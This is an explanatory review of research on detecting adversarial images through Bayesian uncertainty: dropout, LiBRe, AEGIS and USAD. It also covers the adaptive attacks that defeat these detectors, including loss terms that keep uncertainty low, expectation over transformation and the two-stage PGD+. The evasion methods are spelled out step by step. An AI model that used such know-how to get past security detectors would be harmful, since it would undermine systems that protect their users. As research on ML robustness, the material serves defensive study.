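1. An adversarial change pushes an image off the manifold, into a region with no training data.
2. The training data only constrain the network's answers on the manifold, so weight settings that agree there can disagree elsewhere.
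3. Model uncertainty, which measures that disagreement, is therefore higher for adversarial inputs than for clean ones.

A linear model shows how this could work. Suppose the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a positive score means A and a negative one means B, and every training input has $x_2 = 0$. The data determine $w_1$, say as 1, but contain no information about $w_2$. An ordinary model keeps the value $w_2$ had at the start of training. If that value is −3, an attacker can take the clean input (2, 0), which scores 2, and change $x_2$ to 1. The score drops to −1 and the label flips to B. A Bayesian model keeps the whole prior for $w_2$, for example a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. All models drawn from it label the clean input A, but 16% label the altered one B. The draws therefore disagree when the input changes in the direction that fooled the ordinary model.

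The example also shows two ways detection can fail. If the approximate posterior only contains values of $w_2$ near −3, all the draws predict B and the uncertainty is low. If an attacker moves along $x_1$ instead, from 2 to −0.5, every draw changes its prediction, so the draws still agree. The argument for detection holds only if such a move also changes the true label, in which case it doesn't count as an attack.

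### What is assumed and what is tested

The first step, that adversarial changes move an input off the manifold, is an assumption, as Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) say in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. They reason that moving along the manifold can change what an image shows, whereas an adversarial change is not meaningful and so must lead off the manifold. This is plausible but not conclusive, since tilting a digit slightly moves it along the manifold without changing its label.

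The second step holds for an exact posterior over a flexible enough family of models, but it has to be checked for dropout and the other approximations. Most experiments test only the third step, by measuring whether uncertainty rises under attack. A rise is consistent with the argument but doesn't confirm the first step, because models can also disagree on inputs close to a decision boundary.

### Dropout variance and density

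Feinman and colleagues expected a measure of distance from the training data to miss some adversarial inputs, so they paired it with dropout uncertainty. They distinguished adversarial inputs far from the training images of the wrong class from those that end up near them. For the distant ones, they used a density estimate. Let $\phi(x)$ be the values in the network's last hidden layer and $X_t$ the training images of the predicted class $t$. The score is

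$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\big(-\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

which is small when no training image of that class has similar values. For inputs near the wrong class and also near the decision boundary, they relied on Monte Carlo dropout, running each image 50 times and taking the variance of the output probabilities. They conceded that an input near the wrong class but far from the boundary would be hard to catch.

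They tested both scores on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. One of their attacks was the basic iterative method (BIM), essentially PGD without the random start. They ran one version that stops as soon as the label flips and another that continues well past that point. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The first two columns compare each adversarial image with its own original, and the last is for a logistic regression that combines the two scores.

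| Attack | Uncertainty rose | Density fell | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 |
| BIM, stopping at the boundary | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 |
| BIM, carrying on | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| JSMA | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.915 |
| C&W | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 |

In the third row, nearly all of the images had moved away from the training data by the density measure, as the first step predicts, but dropout variance rose in only 4% of them. The draws therefore agreed in a region where they should have disagreed. To achieve this, the attacker only had to continue the attack after the label flipped. On MNIST, the same attack raised the variance in 60.7% of cases. The combined detector still did well on this attack because of the density score.

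Over all attacks, the combined AUROC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. The test was harder than usual because half of the harmless images contained random noise of the same size as the attack, so a detector that only detected noise would have done badly. The two scores are oblivious to the attack algorithm, as Feinman and colleagues say of their whole method, but they trained the logistic regression on examples of the same attacks it was later tested on. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector, though Carlini and Wagner later built one that was.

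### Beyond dropout

Dropout is a crude approximation of the posterior, so the BIM result might be due to dropout alone. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) compared dropout with three other ways of approximating the posterior. Bayes by Backprop fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. Probabilistic backpropagation also uses independent Gaussians, but updates them with the data one piece at a time. The variational matrix Gaussian allows the weights within a layer to be correlated.

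They attacked all four networks on MNIST with a version of FGSM adapted to random weights. It averages the predictions of 100 weight draws and follows the gradient of the loss for that average. Accuracy fell quickly as the perturbation budget grew, so averaging over weights did not make the networks robust. But uncertainty rose in all four, whether measured by total entropy, mutual information or the variation ratio (the share of draws that disagree with the most common label). It also rose when they made the adversarial images on a separate, ordinary network.

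Rawat and colleagues found a similar rise in uncertainty when they added random Gaussian noise to the digits. They take this as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as points far from the training data. The result fits the argument, but it also suggests that a detector would have trouble telling an attack from noise from a bad camera. The resemblance was clearest at a perturbation budget of 0.5, half the full range of a pixel, where anyone can see that something is wrong with the digit.

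Their test on pure noise is less encouraging. They generated images with no digit in them by drawing pixels at random, in one case matching each pixel's mean and spread to MNIST. These images are far from real digits by any sensible measure, yet the network with probabilistic backpropagation was very confident about them, and the others behaved erratically. The second step therefore sometimes fails for these approximations too. The paper also gives no AUROC. Pushing inputs far past the decision boundary defeated dropout variance above, but FGSM is a weak attack that doesn't do this.

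### Total entropy or mutual information

These early papers used different measures of uncertainty without much discussion of the choice. Smith and Gal (2018) argued in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that the choice matters. An image halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous but harmless. Total entropy is high on such an image, so a detector that used it would raise a false alarm, while mutual information stays low.

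They tested this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first mixed the pixels, producing a faint overlay of two digits unlike anything in the training set. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it, to mix the codes of two digits and produce a plausible in-between digit. Total entropy rose in the middle of both blends. Mutual information rose for the overlaid pixels but stayed roughly level for the plausible digits, and this difference held across 3,000 random pairs. The result is fairly direct support for the second step, on images that no attacker had modified.

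Smith and Gal also explained why the variance used by Feinman and colleagues had worked at all. Replace $\ln p$ in the formula for mutual information with its first-order approximation $p - 1$, and what remains is

$$I(y;w) \approx \sum_c \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_{mc}^2 - \bar p_c^{\,2}\Big)$$

where $p_{mc}$ is the probability that draw $m$ gives to class $c$. The right-hand side is the variance of the draws, added up over classes. For two draws of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) it gives 0.020, the same as the exact mutual information to three decimals. For (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) it gives 0.480 against an exact value of 0.637.

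They also noticed a problem with their own proposal. Mutual information can never exceed total entropy, so an attack that makes the averaged prediction very confident in the wrong label drives both towards zero, even if the attacker isn't trying to reduce mutual information. This would explain the BIM images that continued past the boundary.

To see where dropout goes wrong, Smith and Gal compressed each MNIST image to two numbers, rebuilt an image from each point on the resulting plane, and mapped the network's uncertainty about it. The map looked sensible near the real digits, but further out it had holes, where the rebuilt images were nonsense and the network still labelled them with confidence. They attribute the holes to dropout's tendency to sample around a single solution. A small ensemble of dropout networks, each trained from a different starting point, filled some of them.

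For their test on realistic photographs, they adapted a large network pretrained on ImageNet to tell cats from dogs, with dropout only in the retrained final layers. Like Feinman and colleagues, they included noisy images among the harmless ones. With 20 draws per image, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.728 and 0.708 against BIM at budgets of 5 and 10, about 0.66 against an iterative attack with momentum, and 0.557 and 0.529 against a one-step attack. Total entropy from the same draws had an AUROC between 0.05 and 0.07 against the iterative attacks.

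Entropy's AUROC of 0.07 means that the network was nearly always *more* confident on adversarial images than on harmless ones. Smith and Gal treat this result as a failure, and it is one for a detector that flags uncertain inputs. But a detector that flagged unusually confident answers would have scored 0.93, far better than mutual information. An attacker could easily evade such a detector by stopping the attack earlier. Still, the score shows that these attacks were easy to detect from the network's confidence, and that mutual information, the recommended measure, captured little of this signal.

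Smith and Gal do not claim that dropout alone is a convincing defence, and they expect better approximations to work better. They say that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones, but in their cats-and-dogs results, BIM at a budget of 5 changed the label of more images with dropout switched on (90.0%) than with it off (75.7%). Other researchers have since re-examined these experiments.

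### Choosing which units to drop

Ordinary dropout gives every unit in a layer the same chance of being switched off, which adds uncertainty to clean images too and so causes false alarms. In *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) start from the same off-manifold premise but choose the sampling probabilities separately for each image to minimize its uncertainty. They expect this to reduce uncertainty more for clean images than for adversarial ones, which would widen the gap between them. The method needs no retraining.

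Minimising the uncertainty of the final output directly is too hard, so they minimise a bound on the variance of one layer at a time. If unit $i$ has the value $x_i$ and survives with probability $\pi_i$, and the surviving units are scaled up to keep the average unchanged, the variance is at most a constant times

$$\sum_i x_i^2\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\Big)$$

Dropping a unit with a large value causes the most error, so these units should survive more often. When only one unit is drawn per layer, the best survival probabilities are proportional to the size of the values. For example, take two units with values 3 and 1, where a surviving unit is divided by its survival probability to keep its average unchanged. Their expected squared errors sum to 10 with equal chances of survival, and to 6 with chances of 75% and 25%.

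Sheikholeslami and colleagues report markedly better detection than with uniform dropout. They found empirically that adversarial images resist this minimisation, but they do not prove it. The minimisation also departs from Bayesian reasoning, because the distribution over weights now depends on the image under test and no longer represents the uncertainty left by the training data.

### LiBRe: training the uncertainty

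Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe* ("lightweight Bayesian refinement"), went further and trained the uncertainty specifically to detect adversarial inputs. They objected that plain Bayesian networks often classify worse than ordinary ones and take more effort to train, and that the approximations requiring little computation settle around one solution, as Smith and Gal had seen. Their more basic objection was that adversarial inputs are an unusual kind of off-data input, almost identical to clean images and designed to mislead the model. A posterior fitted only to clean data may therefore not be uncertain about them.

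LiBRe starts from an ordinary pretrained network and proceeds as follows:

1. Make 20 copies of the last few layers before the output, for example the last block of a ResNet-50. All copies share the earlier layers. The posterior is then a choice among 20 settings for the last layers, like a deep ensemble that covers only part of the network.
2. Fine-tune on the original task, sending each training image through one copy picked at random. Because the copies learn from different images, they drift apart.
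3. At the same time, add uniform random noise to the training images, run each noisy image through two different copies, and reward the copies for disagreeing.
4. At test time, run the shared layers once and all 20 copies in parallel. Average their predictions for the label, and use the variance of their hidden features as the uncertainty score.

With $\tilde z^{(1)}$ and $\tilde z^{(2)}$ for the features that two copies compute from the same noisy image, the reward in the third step is the average of

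$$\min\big(\|\tilde z^{(1)} - \tilde z^{(2)}\|^2,\ \gamma\big)$$

For two copies, the squared distance is exactly twice the variance that the detector uses as its score, so the training acts directly on that score. The cap $\gamma$ limits how far apart the training pushes the copies. On ImageNet, Deng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 because clean images usually score below that. Six passes over the training data were enough, and accuracy barely changed (76.19%, compared with 76.13% for the original network).

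The table shows AUROCs on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 16. DIM is an iterative attack that randomly transforms the image at each step. "Variational" is a network with a Gaussian distribution over each weight. Both it and dropout use feature variance, as LiBRe does. The last column shows results for attacks that are also optimized to keep LiBRe's uncertainty low.

| Attack | Dropout | Variational | LiBRe | LiBRe, attack aware of it |
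|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.607 | 0.102 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| C&W | 0.980 | 0.780 | 0.985 | 0.036 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.221 |
| DIM | 0.628 | 0.298 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

LiBRe was nearly perfect on all the attacks not designed to evade detection, while the other two did well on some and badly on others. It also caught nearly all adversarial images made using a different network (0.982 or higher, against 0.605 to 0.723 for dropout), and it worked for face recognition and object detection too.

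Deng and colleagues ran an experiment that helps show how much of this is due to Bayesian reasoning. When they added the noise training from the third step to the variational network, its AUROC on FGSM rose from 0.102 to 0.986. So most of the gain on that attack comes from training the network to be uncertain about noisy images, which is not part of the off-data argument. They reason that uniform noise within the budget covers every possible adversarial change. Its range does include them all, but a random draw will almost never land on the few directions that an attacker uses. The training more likely works because the noise and many attacks share grainy patterns, and the copies learn to disagree on those.

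The team also blurred some of the noise during training to add coarser patterns, which they expected to make the detector sensitive to a wider range of attacks. A detector trained this way should also flag harmless noise, and Feinman and colleagues would have counted that as a false alarm.

The choice of score mattered just as much. When Deng and colleagues used the variance of the output probabilities instead of the variance of the hidden features, LiBRe's AUROC fell to 0.361 on PGD and 0.107 on C&W, and dropout's fell to 0.049 and 0.013. Smith and Gal had tied this measure to mutual information, and their bound would suggest the failure, since output probabilities have little room to vary when the model is confidently wrong. Hidden features don't have this limit, which also helps BATer, the detector that compares hidden layers with those of training images.

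The last column of the table comes from an appendix, where Deng and colleagues added a term rewarding low uncertainty to each of ten attacks. The AUROC fell to between 0.04 and 0.25 on seven of them. Values this far below 0.5 mean LiBRe usually assigned lower uncertainty to adversarial images than to clean ones. They say LiBRe is likely to fail against an attacker who has full access to it, and suggest adding adversarial training as a remedy.

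### AEGIS: evidence instead of weight draws

Two detectors from 2026 are described in terms of uncertainty but don't use a distribution over weights. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) tests one image at a time. It makes ten altered copies of the image, using changes such as flips, blur and brightness shifts, and runs them through an ordinary classifier. It then computes five measures of how unstable the results are, such as how often the label changes and how far the hidden features move.

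An evidential classifier turns these five numbers into a verdict. Instead of probabilities, it produces an amount of evidence $e_i \ge 0$ for each of $K = 6$ categories, which are "clean" and five types of attack. With $\alpha_i = e_i + 1$ and $S = \sum_i \alpha_i$, the probability of category $i$ is $\alpha_i / S$ and the uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{K}{S}$$

With no evidence, $S = 6$, every category has a probability of 1/6 and $u = 1$. With 54 units of evidence for "clean" and none for the rest, "clean" has a probability of 55/60, or about 0.92, and $u = 0.1$. This classifier needs only one run, so it takes much less computation than drawing weights. But the classifier has learned to produce $u$, and nothing forces $u$ to be high away from the training data, where disagreement between posterior draws should be high.

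On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, AEGIS had an AUROC of 0.961 for FGSM, 0.942 for PGD and 0.883 for geometric attacks such as rotations. Replacing the evidential classifier with an ordinary one lowered the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.858. The system also has a separate network that sorts images by type of attack, and this network was trained on the same five types used in the test. The AUROC was 0.865 for a combination of PGD and rotation or scaling that the system had not been trained on.

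Boughdiri and colleagues' description of the training seems inconsistent. They state that the evidential classifier was trained only on clean images, yet it is supposed to recognise five kinds of attack, which it would then never have seen. Their security tests use new combinations of attacks and images made on other networks, but no attack designed to get past AEGIS. They list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

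### USAD: judging batches of images

*USAD* ("uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection") compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean images. It decides whether the two could have come from the same source, not whether any particular image is adversarial. The network's weights stay fixed, and "uncertainty" means both how widely the hidden features spread across the batch and how they scatter when the detector adds small random noise to each image.

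The detector combines the differences in these two properties into one number. To see how large that number would be by chance, it pools the batch with the reference set, reshuffles the images into two groups many times and recomputes the number each time. It flags the batch if the real value exceeds 95% of the reshuffled ones, which keeps false alarms to about 5% of clean batches. The paper reports test power, the share of adversarial batches the detector flags at this setting. A power of 1.000 means it flagged every adversarial batch, and is not comparable with an AUROC for single images.

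On CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 4, the test's power was 1.000 with batches of just ten images, all of them adversarial. With batches of 50, it fell to 0.900 when 40% of the images were adversarial and to 0.350 when 20% were. In another experiment, at a budget of 8 and with 10% adversarial images, the power was 0.650 for batches of 50 and 0.961 for batches of 1,000. With 1% adversarial images, it stayed below 0.1 at every batch size, barely above the false alarm rate.

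Larger batches don't solve this. In theory, the test needs about four times as much data to detect adversarial images when their share of the batch halves. The effective amount of data is $nm/(n+m)$ for a reference set of $n$ images and a batch of $m$. With 100 reference images, increasing the batch from 50 to 1,000 only raises this amount from 33 to 91, and no batch size can raise it above 100. An attacker who sends one adversarial image among hundreds of clean ones is therefore fairly safe, even without knowing how the detector works.

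Unlike AEGIS, USAD has been tested against attacks designed to evade it, although its own developers ran them. They modified PGD to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's score low. The spread of the features was easy to disguise, and the power of a test using only that spread fell from 1.000 to 0.186 for batches of ten. The combined test still had a power of 0.818 for batches of ten and 0.998 for batches of twenty. A modified C&W attack was more effective. USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50 adversarial images, while a recent detector for single images caught none of the images made to evade it.

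## The case that detection fails against an attacker who knows of it

One extra term in the attack was enough to take LiBRe from near-perfect detection to worse than chance. The same approach works against any detector whose score $U$ the attacker can compute. To get a wrong label and a low score together, the attacker maximises

$$L\big(\bar p(x+\delta),\, y\big) - \lambda\, U(x+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

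where $\lambda$ sets how much a low score matters. If $\lambda$ is too small, the detector catches the result. If it is too large, the attacker ends up with an input that gets past the detector because the network still labels it correctly.

For detectors that rely on output probabilities, the two goals hardly conflict. Suppose the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and minimises $-\ln \bar p_t(x+\delta)$. Once the averaged prediction gives $t$ a probability of 0.99, total entropy over ten labels is at most 0.078 nats, out of a possible 2.303. Smith and Gal had noticed that mutual information then has to be small too, so the attacker evades detection by both scores without computing either.

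Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, measured how much more an attacker must change an input to keep the model's uncertainty low as well. They looked for the smallest change that gave a wrong label with more than 95% confidence and uncertainty no higher than for the original input. They attacked a Gaussian process classifier because its uncertainty varies more smoothly than a Bayesian network's and is easier to optimise. The attack always succeeded, although the confidence often stopped at about 94.8%. On two digit-recognition tasks, the average change was almost the same size with and without the limit on uncertainty (0.053 both ways for ones and nines, and 0.030 against 0.029 for threes and eights).

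They then gave the same inputs to a Bayesian neural network, which mislabelled many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such measures can't serve as a defence. This is a broad conclusion to draw from two-class problems and a classifier fitted to 750 examples, but later work on larger networks also suggests it.

### Averaging over the randomness

If a detector draws new weights for every input, the attacker can't know which weights it will use, and an attack that works on one draw may fail on the next. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore attacked the average over the defence's randomness, a method called expectation over transformation. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a few draws at each step.

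Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out why more draws help. Take a linear model with two labels. Let $m$ be the margin of the clean input under the defender's draws, $g$ the gradient of that margin, and $\alpha$ the angle between the attacker's change $\delta$ and the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If $\cos\alpha$ is positive, the attack fails exactly when

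$$\frac{m}{\|g\|\cos\alpha} > \|\delta\|$$

and if it is zero or negative, the attack fails however large the change. Randomness protects the model by making the attacker aim in slightly the wrong direction. Suppose the random part of a single draw's gradient is three times as long as the average gradient. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine between the attacker's estimate and the average gradient is then about 0.32 with one draw, 0.73 with ten and 0.96 with a hundred. The defender's own draws also differ from the average, so $\cos\alpha$ never quite reaches 1. Some protection remains, but the attacker can remove most of it by paying for more computation.

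The same holds when a defence randomly transforms the image instead of the weights. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) explains that noisy gradients slow the attacker down, but describes an attack that left even a carefully tuned defence with almost no robustness.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, shows that skipping the averaging can overstate robustness. Adv-BNN is a Bayesian network with adversarial training, and its developers had attacked it with one fresh weight draw per step. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, its robust accuracy under that attack was 37.6% at a budget of 0.035 and 21.1% at 0.07. Averaging the gradient over several draws cut these figures to 30.3% and 8.6%. An ordinary adversarially trained network that Zimmermann had tuned scored 30.6% and 10.8%, so the random weights no longer showed an advantage.

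Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the average prediction, not the average of the losses on separate draws. An attack on the average loss puts effort into draws that already give the wrong label. Suppose there are two labels, and three draws give the correct one probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, for an average of 0.60. Lowering the 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the average loss by 1.54 but leaves the average prediction at 0.60. Lowering one 0.9 to 0.4 raises the average loss by only 0.27, but the average prediction drops to 0.43 and the label flips.

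This problem mostly disappears in a targeted attack, because the attacker *minimises* a loss for label $t$, and that loss is largest for the draws that do not yet produce $t$. Averaging the separate losses therefore concentrates the optimisation on those draws, which is what the attacker needs, especially to evade a detector that measures disagreement between draws.

### Breaking the dropout detector

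Carlini and Wagner made a targeted attack of this kind on the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. They first checked that the detector worked against attackers who didn't know about it. Using 30 dropout runs per image, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA inputs on MNIST, with a false positive rate under 1%. It caught 75% of the inputs from their own stronger C&W attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

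Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an eleventh label, whose score rose above the others whenever dropout variance passed the threshold. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples this produced. They looked for a fault in their attack rather than counting this as a success for the defence. Dropout variance is calculated from the output probabilities, which change by several orders of magnitude during an attack, while the logits change by about one, so no single weighting could balance the two.

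They therefore dropped the variance from the objective altogether. They fixed $K$ dropout patterns, which gave them $K$ ordinary networks, and minimised the sum of the attack losses over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z_j(x')_i$ is the logit that network $j$ gives to label $i$. Each term falls as the target label's logit rises relative to the others, and stops falling once its lead reaches $\kappa$, so pushing a fooled network further gains nothing. If enough networks classify $x'$ as $t$, a network with a new dropout pattern will probably do so too, and the variance will be low. This attack fooled both the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

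The attack did need larger changes to the images. On MNIST the average $L_2$ distance rose from 2.05 for the unprotected network to 3.68, at which point people can begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but the changes remained invisible. Two defences that trained a network to recognise adversarial inputs raised the MNIST distance only to 2.26 and 2.31.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and considered dropout the only one they had not completely broken. They argued that an input has to fool almost every dropout pattern, which is about as hard as fooling a separately trained network. They tested this by attacking one network and trying the results on another trained on different data. The MNIST images fooled the second network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when their distance from the originals rose to 4.23. So attackers without the defender's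 weights did nearly as well as attackers who had them. Carlini and Wagner called randomisation the most promising direction for future work, and thought it might succeed if someone found a way to stop adversarial inputs from transferring between networks.

The density score that Feinman and colleagues paired with dropout did worse. On CIFAR-10, 80% of C&W images had a higher density than their originals, whereas Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for 92.4%. Carlini and Wagner call this surprising but don't explain it. Their attack set-up was different, with targeted attacks only, so the two results may not be directly comparable. On MNIST, the score detected attacks by attackers unaware of it, but an adaptive attack evaded it at an average distance of 3.81.

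### Coding errors in the Bayesian experiments

Feng and colleagues asked whether Bayesian methods better than dropout would resist such attacks. They first examined the published evidence that Bayesian networks are naturally robust and found mistakes in the code behind it.

All the code they examined contained the same mistake. A Bayesian network outputs an average of probabilities, which softmax has already computed from logits. Standard attack software expects logits, so it applies softmax again. With ten labels, this reduces a predicted probability of 1 to 0.23. The attack follows the gradient of this flattened prediction, which makes it weaker.

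In Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs experiment, Feng and colleagues found two further errors:

- The network's normalisation layers stayed in training mode, in which they rescale each image using statistics from the rest of its batch. Clean, noisy and adversarial images went through in separate batches, so the network's uncertainty could depend on which group an image belonged to.
- The noisy images had pixel values on a 0–255 scale, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This made them nearly identical to one another, and the network had very little uncertainty about them. Since they counted as harmless, the detector looked better than it was.

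After the corrections, rejecting the most uncertain images didn't improve accuracy on the rest, so the detector did no better than random rejection. Mutual information was no better than total entropy. A stronger attack, which first made the network misclassify images with dropout off and then lowered the uncertainty with dropout on, cut accuracy to 2%. The AUROCs from that experiment are therefore unreliable, including the very low ones for total entropy, which had seemed to show that the attacks were easy to detect from the network's confidence. The criticism doesn't apply to Smith and Gal's separate experiment with blended digits.

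The other main case began with *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, in which Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) proved that, in a suitable limit of unlimited data, the gradient of a Bayesian network's loss averages to zero over the posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the argument for infinitely wide networks whose data lie on a manifold. Moving along the manifold doesn't change the loss, so any remaining gradient points off it. For every set of weights there is another with the same loss and the opposite off-manifold gradient. The two gradients cancel, so an attack that follows the average gradient would have no direction to move in. Similarly, in the linear model in the previous section, $w_2$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so its average effect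 is zero.

The experiments seemed to support the theorem. On MNIST, Carbone and colleagues reported 97.0% robust accuracy under PGD for a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Feng and colleagues found that the experiment's code averaged the gradients of separate losses and applied softmax twice. The logits were also so large that the computation overflowed, making the gradients exactly zero for many images. After they corrected the attack and scaled down the logits while computing it, robust accuracy was 2.19%. For the network trained with variational inference, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem, but they do dispute that it explains the original results. The gradients vanished largely because of numerical error, not because opposing weights cancelled.

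For a third defence, Zhang and others (2021) added a penalty during training to make a Bayesian network more robust. They tested it by attacking a single random draw of the weights, with a step size thousands of times larger than the perturbation budget. On MNIST at a budget of 0.16, the network had 11.4% accuracy under that attack and 4.2% under a corrected one.

### The two-stage attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary variational inference and function-space variational inference. The last method, which they regard as the best of the approximate ones, fits a distribution over the functions a network can compute instead of over its weights. A 40-step PGD attack reduced every network's accuracy to below 7%, about the same as for ordinary networks.

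A detector could still be useful if those wrong answers came with high uncertainty. The PGD+ attack was designed to test this. It uses 40 steps to search for a wrong label and another 40 to lower total entropy, staying within the budget around the original image throughout. Each step averages over ten weight draws. In tests, PGD+ worked better than 80 steps aimed at the label alone or at a weighted mix of both goals.

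Feng and colleagues measured detection by average selective accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. The detector rejects the most uncertain inputs first, and the accuracy on the remaining inputs is averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector starts at 50% accuracy and reaches 100% once it has rejected the adversarial half. A random detector stays at 50%, and the worst detector rejects all the clean images first and drops to 0%. They put the average scores of these three detectors at 87.5, 50 and 12.5, respectively.

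The outer two figures assume that accuracy changes in a straight line. But each rejection also shrinks the set that remains, so a perfect detector that has rejected a share $r$ of the inputs has an accuracy of $0.5/(1-r)$, which curves. Averaging the exact curves gives about 84.7 for a perfect detector and 15.3 for the worst. (A score can be higher if the attack leaves some adversarial inputs correctly labelled.)

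| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.16 | 60.16 | 47.73 | 41.30 | not tested | not tested |
| Dropout | 24.58 | 27.33 | 31.92 | 28.89 | 22.85 | 19.73 |
| Variational | 35.28 | 20.28 | 30.68 | 24.92 | 19.78 | 19.89 |
| Function-space variational | 38.79 | 17.52 | 30.94 | 24.17 | 20.82 | 20.09 |

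All three methods tested on CIFAR-10 scored about 20, close to the worst possible. Their detectors mostly rejected the clean images and kept the adversarial ones. Plain PGD ignores uncertainty, but it did nearly as much damage on CIFAR-10 as PGD+ because it continues well past the decision boundary, as BIM did against dropout variance.

FGSM was far less effective, with scores of 77 to 85 on CIFAR-10. This is compatible with Rawat and colleagues' finding that uncertainty rises under FGSM.

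Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did better against PGD+ than the other methods, but not well enough to be a usable defence. On MNIST it scored 60.16, so it still rejected more adversarial images than clean ones. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, it scored 41.30, which is worse than random but well above the rest.

The detectors in this test used only total entropy from the output probabilities. The test did not include hidden-layer detectors such as BATer and LiBRe, whose performance had already dropped under attacks by their own developers.

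### Steering the whole prediction

PGD+ is a heuristic that Feng and colleagues chose because it worked. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, give a more general method. The attacker writes down the whole distribution that the model should predict, $\pi_A(y)$, and looks for an allowed input $x'$ that brings the model's actual prediction as close to it as possible:

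$$\min_{x'} \; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\bar p(y \mid x')\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. If $\pi_A$ puts all the probability on a wrong label $t$, the divergence reduces to $-\ln \bar p_t(x')$, the objective of the simple targeted attack described above. Other choices of $\pi_A$ let the attacker set the prediction and its uncertainty separately, in regression as well as classification. The attacker needs only samples from the posterior. The gradient is a ratio of two averages, so a plain sample estimate of it is somewhat biased. Arce and colleagues remove this bias by combining samples of different sizes. A second version of the attack steers a single average, such as the expected value of the prediction.

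In one test, a small variational network trained on MNIST digits received images of letters, about which it should be uncertain. With changes limited to an $L_2$ norm of 0.5, the attack nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and unaltered digits, although lowering entropy was harder than raising it. Hiding an adversarial digit is a slightly different task, since a letter has no correct label among the digits, but a detector based on entropy would have to catch both kinds of input.

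They also varied what the attacker knew. In their example, a winery slightly alters the chemical measurements it reports so that a Bayesian network overestimates the wine's value. The true measurements give an expected value of about 1.4, and the winery wants 3. A winery that didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as one that knew everything. One with a third of the training data missed the target by 0.73 on average, and one that knew only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements missed by 1.36. The network had only three hidden neurons, so the example is weak evidence about real systems, but it suggests that keeping the model secret would provide limited protection.

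### If a detector worked, so would a classifier

These results concern particular detectors, and a new one could turn out better. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt that one will. He calls a detector robust on a clean input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust within $\epsilon/2$.

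The classifier receives an input $\hat x$, which may be an altered version of $x$, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return its label.

Suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. Every input in the search is then within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x$, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. The search always finds an accepted input, because $x$ itself is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. So the classifier always returns the correct label. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

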